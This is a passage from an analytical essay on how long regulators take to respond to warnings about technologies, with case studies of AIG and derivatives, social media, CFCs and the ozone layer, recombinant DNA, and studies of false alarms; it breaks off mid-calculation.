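American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with over $1 trillion in assets and the highest credit rating. Its Financial Products subsidiary sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities. According to the official conclusions that Insurance Journal (2011) reprinted, AIG put up no collateral at the start, set aside no reserves and did not hedge against losses. It believed it would never have to pay. AIG's rating made its promises to pay look safe when it couldn't keep them, although Greenspan had cited high credit ratings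 as a protection for traders.

According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), after homeowners began to default, AIG's customers demanded tens of billions of dollars in collateral in the summer of 2008. These demands threatened AIG's credit rating, which led to further demands. By early September the company was running out of cash.

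The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, had authority over AIG but did not recognise the danger in the company's swaps, or even understand that its own duties extended to the Financial Products unit. AIG had also run much of the swaps business from London. Its securities lending programme also put the company and some of its insurance subsidiaries at risk.

The lack of rules had left officials without basic information. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. Born had raised reporting and record-keeping, among other subjects, ten years earlier. Officials were uninformed partly because they had decided not to investigate, as had happened with leaded petrol.

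### The emergency response

Once the crisis came, the government acted within days. On 16 September 2008, after a one-day attempt to arrange a private rescue, the New York Fed gave AIG an $85 billion credit line. Total support reached $182 billion, including $49.1 billion from a bailout programme that Congress created that autumn. This is good evidence for the view that governments find the will and the legal means to act in an emergency.

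The emergency loan to AIG helped because the company's immediate problem was a lack of money, which a central bank can supply almost at once. The firms AIG owed received full payment, so its problem did not spread to them. The loan could not repair the wider damage. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their mortgage payments.

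The government had also not prepared well for the AIG rescue. The Congressional Oversight Panel rejected officials' claim that they could only let AIG fail or pay everyone in full. It thought they could have sought a private or shared rescue earlier, but they had concentrated on Lehman until little time remained. The government also encouraged markets to expect more bailouts by paying sophisticated investors in full for risky bets. The inquiry commission said that the government's decisions to save the bank Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and then save AIG had increased the panic.

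### How much did derivatives matter?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that over-the-counter derivatives "contributed significantly" to the crisis and that the 2000 Act was "a key turning point". Credit default swaps reassured investors in risky mortgage securities, which helped lenders sell more of them. Banks also used the swaps to create "synthetic" securities, which were bets on real mortgage securities and multiplied the losses when the real ones fell in value. Goldman Sachs alone sold more than $70 billion of the synthetic securities. Millions of hidden contracts between large firms also made it hard to tell which would fail next.

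Three commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, which lists ten essential causes, beginning with abundant cheap credit and a housing bubble. They argue that derivatives unrelated to credit played no meaningful part, and that blaming the crisis on unregulated derivatives alone is too simple. Britain, Spain and Ireland had housing bubbles too, and large financial firms failed in European countries, many of which had stricter regulation than the United States.

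The dissenters are persuasive about most of the $672.6 trillion in derivatives. Better rules for swaps would not have stopped cheap credit, and a housing crash would probably have caused a recession anyway. But the two sides are closer on AIG, because the dissenters attribute its failure partly to ineffective regulation and supervision. Their ten causes of the crisis also include the risk that one firm's failure would spread to its trading partners.

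Their European comparison doesn't show whether Born's approach would have helped, because Europe may have had stricter banking rules but had not tried regulating swaps. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, said he knew of no major country that had directly regulated the over-the-counter market in nearly thirty years. Levitt and Greenspan later acknowledged that deregulating credit default swaps had contributed to the crisis.

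The commission's majority also found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it, so missing powers can't explain everything. Since 1994, for example, the Federal Reserve had been able to set standards for mortgages from every lender in the country, but it declined to act effectively despite repeated warnings about reckless lending. Born quotes the Fed's general counsel as explaining, "The mind-set was there should be no regulation". The financial industry encouraged that attitude, spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis.

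### The Dodd-Frank Act

Congress reversed course with the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after AIG's rescue. The Act required firms to put many standard swaps through clearinghouses and to post collateral, or margin, on many of the rest. If the seller in the earlier example had needed to post 10% collateral in advance, its $100 million would have supported at most $1 billion of protection instead of $2 billion.

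Agencies then had to write the rules. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013. Margin rules for swaps outside clearinghouses began with the largest firms in September 2016 and reached the last group in September 2022. AIG needed rescuing 14 years after GAO's 1994 warning, compulsory clearing began after about 19 years, and the margin rules were fully phased in after 28.

Other countries took even longer to regulate some contracts. Wealth Professional's *OSC pegs Canada's OTC derivatives market at $121 trillion* (2026) reports that Canada has only now brought certain credit default swaps into its compulsory clearing system.

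The market survived the rules, although some opponents of regulation had feared in 1998 that rules would destroy it. The BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* put the contracts' market value at $21.8 trillion, and ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) reports that the notional amount grew by 20.7% during 2025. The fear that rules would drive business abroad was more reasonable in 1998, when no other major country regulated swaps directly. After the crisis, other financial centres were writing similar rules, so dealers had less to gain by moving.

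## How long did regulation of social media take?

Congress deliberately deregulated swaps over one regulator's objections, and it gave social media companies a similar freedom before they existed. The two American laws that mattered most to those companies were eight and six years old when Facebook launched in February 2004.

### Laws older than the platforms

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post. Prodigy removed offensive messages from its boards, and the court thought this made it a publisher. CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate, had won a similar case in 1991. Online services therefore had a legal reason to leave everything up.

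Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to fix this. Under it, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, even if the service removes some posts. Federal crimes and copyright are exceptions. Courts soon read the law broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a prankster posted ads on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The ads gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who received death threats. Zeran sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts, but in 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even after he had complained.

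That protection suited a message board, which mostly stores what people write. A modern platform also ranks posts, recommends strangers' videos and sends notifications to bring users back. This is one of the problems Bennett Moses described, where a rule covers too much once the technology has changed.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children, and to other services only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Most platforms banned under-13s and asked new users for a date of birth. Companies had a reason not to check ages more carefully, because the law would apply if they learned that a user was under 13.

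### Three warnings

In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, charged that Facebook let apps collect data about people whose friends had installed them, even if those people had restricted their profiles. Facebook settled without a fine and promised not to mislead users again. In 2014 about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz whose maker collected data on up to 87 million people in the same way. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, though nobody has shown that the data changed many votes. Facebook learned of this in 2015, but most users found out from newspapers in March 2018. Britain's privacy regulator fined the company £500,000, the maximum under the law in force when the data was collected, and the FTC fined it $5 billion in 2019.

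Activists and researchers began warning Facebook in 2013 that people in Myanmar were using it to incite violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In early 2015 the company had two content reviewers who spoke Burmese. The army attacked Rohingya villages in August 2017, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that at least 10,000 people had probably died and that Facebook's response to hate speech had been "slow and ineffective". The army planned and carried out the killing, so nobody knows how many people would have lived if Facebook had acted sooner. The mission asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence.

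In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and Congress thousands of internal documents. One slide from 2019 reported that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that girls struggling with 11 other issues, such as loneliness, more often said Instagram helped than that it made things worse. The research also relied on teenagers' own opinions about what caused their feelings, so it couldn't establish the size of the harm. But it showed that the company had evidence, unavailable to outsiders, of a possible harm.

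### The new laws

The European Union proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020 and began applying it to the largest platforms in August 2023. The strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026). These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create.

The British government published its plans in April 2019. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, more than six years after the plans. Australia was much faster. Its parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill, and the rule took effect in December 2025.

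| Harm | Specific warning | Broad rule takes effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps collecting friends' data | FTC complaint, 2011 | EU's general data protection law, 2018 | 7 years |
| Incitement to violence | Activists' warnings about Myanmar, 2013 | EU's Digital Services Act, 2023 | 10 years |
| Harm to teenagers | Haugen's documents, 2021 | UK child-safety duties, 2025 | 4 years |

The four-year figure for teenagers understates the delay because the count starts late. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide online, and her father's campaign helped bring about the British law. The delay is about eight years counted from her death and 21 counted from Facebook's launch. The table also measures only the time until a rule applied somewhere. The response lag is longer if the rule doesn't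 work or doesn't cover the people affected, as with the European law, which doesn't protect anyone in Myanmar.

### How the new laws are working

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. According to its list of actions, it had imposed three fines by 6 November 2026, and only the first was on a social network.

| Company | Case opened | Fine | Time taken |
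|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |

*European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that X's offences included selling "blue checkmarks" that misled users about which accounts were genuine. The fine had little to do with the harms that had worried legislators most.

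Two cases against TikTok show how much easier it is to change a new feature than an established one. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it within two days, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it. The Commission had opened another case in February 2024, which covered TikTok's addictive design. It did not issue preliminary findings in that case until February 2026, and by early November it had not listed a final decision. The findings concern long-established features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. TikTok's business depends on those features, whereas it could drop the rewards scheme with little loss.

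Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced cases since April 2024 without a fine. In July 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that the design of both platforms encourages addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). In late November Meta avoided a fine in another case by promising to make illegal posts easier to report (CNA, *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*, 2026). The EU's technology chief said users would no longer have to click up to 20 times to report one.

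Three days later, the Commission issued a preliminary finding on fraud. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), it found that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk in its annual reports, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through four of them. The Digital Services Act had therefore made Meta report the problem every year but had not made Meta fix it. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is more hopeful because the Commission has started to reject weak assessments. For example, the Commission called Meta's account of how many under-13s use its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary".

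Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has imposed more fines but collected little money. Griffiths (2026), its head of online safety, wrote to a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that total. Most early cases concerned small foreign services with no British assets to seize. Ofcom began with small services because they posed specific dangers. Fines should be easier to collect from the largest companies, which do have British assets.

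### Australia's minimum age

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year study of the new minimum age for social media and has surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Three months after the rule began, more than eight in ten teenagers still used social media. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%.

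The second figure is the fairer test, because the rule bans accounts and people can watch some videos without an account. A drop of ten points is progress, but about four in five of the children who would have had accounts still did. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another study, which found that 85% of 12-to-15-year-olds still used social media. The main weakness is checking ages. The government has compared the rule to minimum drinking ages (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*), and those laws can also do some good without stopping everyone. But a child who leaves a platform while most friends stay on it loses touch with them, so a ban that only a fifth of account holders obey may bring much less than a fifth of the benefit of full compliance.

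Britain announced its own ban for under-16s in June 2026, before eSafety published these results. The ban is due to start in March 2027 on ten large platforms. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that Ofcom has approved four ways to check ages: photo identification, bank records, digital identity services and face scans. Ofcom judged that asking users their age, the platforms' usual method since the 1998 American law, does not work.

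### Congress and the courts

The US Congress has passed a few narrow laws. In 2018 it removed Section 230's protection for some sex-trafficking cases, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down intimate images posted without the subject's consent. It has not yet passed a general law on children's online safety. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

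In 2026 both parties in both chambers of Congress wanted a law but couldn't agree on one. The House passed its own package in June by 267 votes to 117. It left out the "duty of care" that senators consider essential, which would oblige platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved a version that the two chambers would still have to reconcile with the House package (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

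Meanwhile lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over how companies had designed their products rather than what users had posted. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted this approach in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Parents said the filter had encouraged three young men to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash.

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the same reasoning to addictive design. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube followed within days. The sum is trivial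 for companies of this size, but many similar claims are pending. The jury had to decide only whether these products had harmed one person, so its verdict is weak evidence about teenagers in general.

### Do the platforms harm teenagers?

The best evidence of harm comes from comparisons in which people did not choose whether to use a platform. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. The design is strong, but the study covers only students using an early Facebook, which had no smartphone app or recommended videos.

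*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with about 35,000 adult users before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. For women under 25 who left Instagram, it improved by about 0.11.

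Evidence on younger teenagers is mostly observational. Riehm and colleagues (2019), in *Associations Between Time Spent Using Social Media and Internalizing and Externalizing Problems Among US Youth*, followed 6,595 Americans who were 12 to 15 at the start. Those who used social media for three to six hours a day had about a 60% higher relative risk of later problems such as anxiety and depression than those who didn't use it. The researchers adjusted for earlier mental health but could not rule out that something else in the teenagers' lives caused both the social media use and the later problems.

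Sceptics have strong studies too. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in thousands of ways, so that the result would not depend on one convenient choice of method. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Critics replied that this figure mixed boys with girls and social media with television, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media.

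Coyne and colleagues (2020), in *Does time spent using social media impact mental health?*, surveyed 500 young people every year from age 13 to 20. When someone spent more time on social media than usual, their anxiety and depression did not get worse the next year. Ferguson (2024), in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health*, combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Many of those experiments were short, and people who give up a habit for a few days may feel worse before they feel better.

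The two sides' numbers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. For example, if one teenager in ten is a heavy user, and 16% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of other teenagers, heavy users have a 60% higher risk of depression, as in Riehm's study. Yet heavy use would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in who is depressed, which is below Orben and Przybylski's upper limit.

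A small average effect can also matter when it reaches nearly everyone. If 10% of teenagers are above some threshold for serious depression, and social media shifts the whole bell curve up by 0.085 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.6%, or 16,000 more cases per million teenagers. But if the true effect is zero, which is consistent with Ferguson's result, there are no additional cases. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. That conclusion describes the evidence fairly, but it doesn't show that the platforms are safe for every child.

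Social media is a poor fit for Gans's model, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of the economy that uses a technology. The clearest natural experiment was possible only because some colleges had Facebook and others did not. Once nearly every teenager had an account, researchers lost their comparison group, as they had with lead. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Researchers can't learn what would happen if a whole class quit together by paying one person to quit. The products also keep changing, and the companies hold the best data. More than twenty years of use by billions of people did not solve the information problem. A staged launch with independent measurement from the start would probably have taught researchers more.

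### Three causes of delay

Legal immunity explains why American courts did so little for so long, but not why legislatures were slow, since they could have changed the law. An EU law of 2000 gave platforms narrower immunity, protecting them only while they did not know about illegal posts, yet the EU did not adopt the Digital Services Act until 2022. The US Constitution's protection of free speech also caused some of the American delay. In 2023, a federal judge blocked, on free speech grounds, a California law on the design of online services for children.

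Disputed evidence is a good explanation for the delay over teenagers' mental health, and it partly justifies the delay. Banning teenagers from social media takes away friendships and information as well as risks. But there was no serious dispute that fraud, incitement to murder and taking people's data without permission were harmful, and the response to those was slow too.

The remaining cause is dependence on the platforms, a form of entrenchment. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. They needed $59 on average if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave together. Many used TikTok because the others did, so no student could solve the problem by quitting alone.

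Governments depend on the platforms as well. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week to resist a bill that would make it pay publishers, and also blocked the pages of health departments and emergency services. The government amended the bill. Dependence probably matters more now than in 2006, when a rule on how platforms handle children would have affected far fewer people and much less revenue.

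None of the three explains the failure in Myanmar well. The country's army was inciting the violence, so its government was not going to stop it. The governments with real power over Facebook were abroad and had little reason to hurry.

### What could be undone

Platforms can reverse many of their design choices. TikTok withdrew its rewards scheme in less than four months, and any company could turn off autoplay with a software update. Banks can sometimes refund victims of scams. A country can rerun an election, as Romania did after its constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential vote. The court cited manipulation that had favoured a candidate on TikTok. Rerunning the election took five months and left many voters angry.

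Other harms were partly reversible at best. Facebook closed the route the quiz had used to collect data, but nobody could be sure every copy of the data was gone. A teenager can recover from depression but can't get back the years of school and friendship it spoiled.

The deaths were irreversible. The FTC's $5 billion fine came two years after the massacres in Myanmar and concerned privacy.

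## When have regulators acted in time?

Leaded petrol, derivatives and social media are well known partly because they were regulated very late, so they can't show that slow regulation is normal. Governments acted earlier against ozone-destroying chemicals, and biologists paused the first risky genetic engineering experiments before anyone was hurt.

### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, whose team had discovered the lead additive, also introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930. They were a safe replacement for the toxic or flammable gases then used in refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

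In June 1974, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom helps turn ozone into ordinary oxygen and can then do it again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

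The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies, dates the ban to 1977, but American agencies proposed it that year and completed it in 1978. Most of Europe did nothing similar until several years later. Spray cans were an easy place to start because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

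In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The models had not predicted this "ozone hole". Clouds that form in the very cold air over Antarctica were speeding up the loss of ozone.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty, which every country has since joined, required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to end almost all production by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

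The Montreal Protocol is a good example of a correctable decision. Scientists reassess the ozone layer every four years, and governments tightened the treaty's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. The level of these chemicals is a better measure of progress than the size of the hole in any one year, which depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and the American oceans and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), attributes this to unusually strong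 polar winds. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

On current policies, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Space debris and emissions of CFC-like chemicals used as industrial ingredients could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

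The world acted too late to prevent extra skin cancers from a thinner ozone layer, or the ozone hole itself, which will have opened every spring for more than 80 years by the time it recovers. But it did act in time to prevent much greater ozone loss. Simulations by NASA scientists suggest that if CFC use had kept growing, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

The ozone response was also slower than its reputation suggests. The American ban came four years after the first warning, the treaty came after 13 years, and production in rich countries ended after 22. The deep American cut in petrol lead came 21 years after Patterson's 1965 paper. The ozone response succeeded largely because Molina and Rowland warned of the damage before any was visible, and because the damage grew slowly.

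### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference that summer published a letter warning that some recombinant DNA might be dangerous.

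In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Laboratories would use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside, and would add sealed cabinets and filtered air for the more dangerous experiments. The participants thought some experiments should not go ahead at all.

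The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding, which made them binding on most American university researchers but not on companies. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none.

Recombinant DNA research has caused no known outbreak. That could mean the precautions worked or that there was little danger to begin with. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that the laboratory bacteria were safer than people had feared. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but later called the alarm a mistake. If he was right, the mistake still did fairly little harm. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and American regulators approved the first medicine made with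 the technique, human insulin, in 1982.

### What the faster cases had in common

| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | Effective control | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 | 1973 | 1986 | Not for children already exposed |
| Derivatives, US | 1994 | 2013 | 2022 | Partly; many families lost their homes |
| Social media | 2011 to 2021, depending on the harm | 2018 to 2025 | Not yet | Partly; the deaths can't |
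| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978 | 1996 | Mostly, by about 2066 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973 | 1976 | 1976 | No known harm, but an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall |

A small number of producers makes a technology easier to control, but doesn't make a government want to control it. People often credit the success on ozone to the small number of companies making CFCs and their ability to develop substitutes, and both helped. Similarly, few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work, and weakened bacteria offered a safer option. But leaded petrol also had few producers and known alternatives, fifteen dealers did much of the American derivatives business, and a handful of companies run the largest social networks.

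Measurable harm can't be the whole explanation either. Negotiators could see the ozone hole on a map, but the American spray-can ban came seven years before the hole was discovered, and regulators acted on recombinant DNA when there was no harm to measure.

Two other differences look more important. The first is who controlled the research. Molina and Rowland worked at a public university and Farman at a publicly funded institute, so the makers of CFCs could dispute their findings but not suppress them. The lead industry, by contrast, controlled most of the research on its product for forty years.

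The second is how much the people subject to the rules stood to lose. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, but they were a small part of its business, and it could hope to sell the replacements. The biologists gave up a few months of certain experiments, and there was hardly any industry yet to object. But Ethyl's main product was the lead additive itself. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only two fast cases, both picked because they were fast.

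### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency made the best-known attempt to learn from a larger set of cases in a 2001 volume covering 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year. The agency concluded that governments had ignored early warnings and even ["loud and late"] ones.

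The editors picked well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, so that they could judge how well governments had responded. All 14 were "false negatives", hazards that governments had treated as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described, including Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs. The agency disclosed this and asked them to be objective. They knew their subjects well, but people who gave or studied a warning may overestimate how clear it was to others at the time.

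The agency also looked for cases in which governments had restricted something that turned out to be safe. It invited industry representatives to submit examples but found none suitable. Some people recommended an American publication describing about 25 supposed scares, but did not take up an offer to include the strongest half dozen.

A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and other cases. The editors again chose the topics on the advice of experts, including members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for occupational and environmental health. Most cases were again failures, although PreventionWeb notes that five show the benefits of responding quickly.

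### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

The second volume also includes a direct test of the claim that regulators often overreact. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had actually imposed some measure, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Their full list breaks down as follows:

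- 28 were real risks.
- 32 were still undecided.
- 11 had never led to regulation.
- 7 looked harmless only because critics had considered part of the risk.
- 6 involved a trade-off in which reducing one risk could increase another.
- 4 were false alarms.

The real risks that critics had dismissed as scares included acid rain, second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer, which led to one of the best examples of successful regulation. The four false alarms prompted a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food to kill germs, and a government decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

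Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of this analysis called highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating disputed statistical associations as proof of cause and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The objection has some force, since the 28 real risks include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. The 32 undecided cases matter even more, because if all of them turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four.

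Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out rules that addressed a real risk but were too strict. Their study is good evidence that critics' lists of scares are unreliable, but it can't support the study's broader conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. Critics chose one set of cases and environmental health experts chose the other, and neither set is a fair sample of what regulators do.

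### What a false alarm can cost

The swine flu campaign is the best-measured of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the campaign in December, and no pandemic occurred.

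The vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients. That implies roughly 200 to 400 cases, some of them fatal. The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost another $100 million, bringing the total to about $224 million.

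This may still have been a reasonable bet. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If a new pandemic had cost the same and the campaign had prevented half of the loss, the campaign would have been worth its financial cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, because a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic.

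But officials could have made the decision easier to correct. One member of the vaccine advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly debated the idea, and some members privately thought distribution would take too long. Tests on volunteers and monkeys then suggested the virus was mild, but the campaign went ahead.

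Restricting a technology also differs from vaccinating people because much of the harm comes from lost benefits, which are harder to measure. The US Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. The Department of Agriculture later estimated that irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs, and that treating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene might have prevented the same illnesses.

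False alarms can also make it harder to act on the next real warning. Mazur points out that regulators lose credibility when they act on a warning that proves false.

### The selection problem

A disaster that regulators prevent leaves little evidence, because there are no victims, lawsuits or official inquiries. In the early 1970s, for example, the United States banned human food and animal feed containing meat from sheep or goats with scrapie, a brain disease. The European Environment Agency thinks this may have helped the country avoid "mad cow disease", but few people remember the ban, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without it.

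A list of failures can't show how often regulators fail, and neither can a list of successes. Suppose regulators in one country stop 90 of the 100 serious dangers they face, while regulators in another stop only 10 of 100. A historian who studies ten famous disasters from each country will find ten failures in both, so the regulators will look equally bad.

A fairer sample would start with warnings, before anyone knew whether they were right. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did something close to this, using an earlier researcher's collection of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government officials or campaign groups, while the amount of publicity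 a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right.

That is a much higher rate of false warnings than one might expect from Hansen and Tickner's count, but the two studies measure different things. Many false warnings never lead to a rule. Mazur's count doesn't include how often regulators acted on the 18 valid warnings before serious harm occurred, which is the number that matters most here, and it leaves out dangers that nobody warned about. Regulators' overall success rate is unknown and could be much better than the famous cases suggest.

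### When one miss is too many

Critics of the near-zero estimate can reply that even a very good record isn't enough if a single failure is irreversible. Suppose regulators have a 95% chance of stopping each danger, and that these chances are independent. If they face ten dangers that could each cause irreversible harm, the chance of at least one failure is

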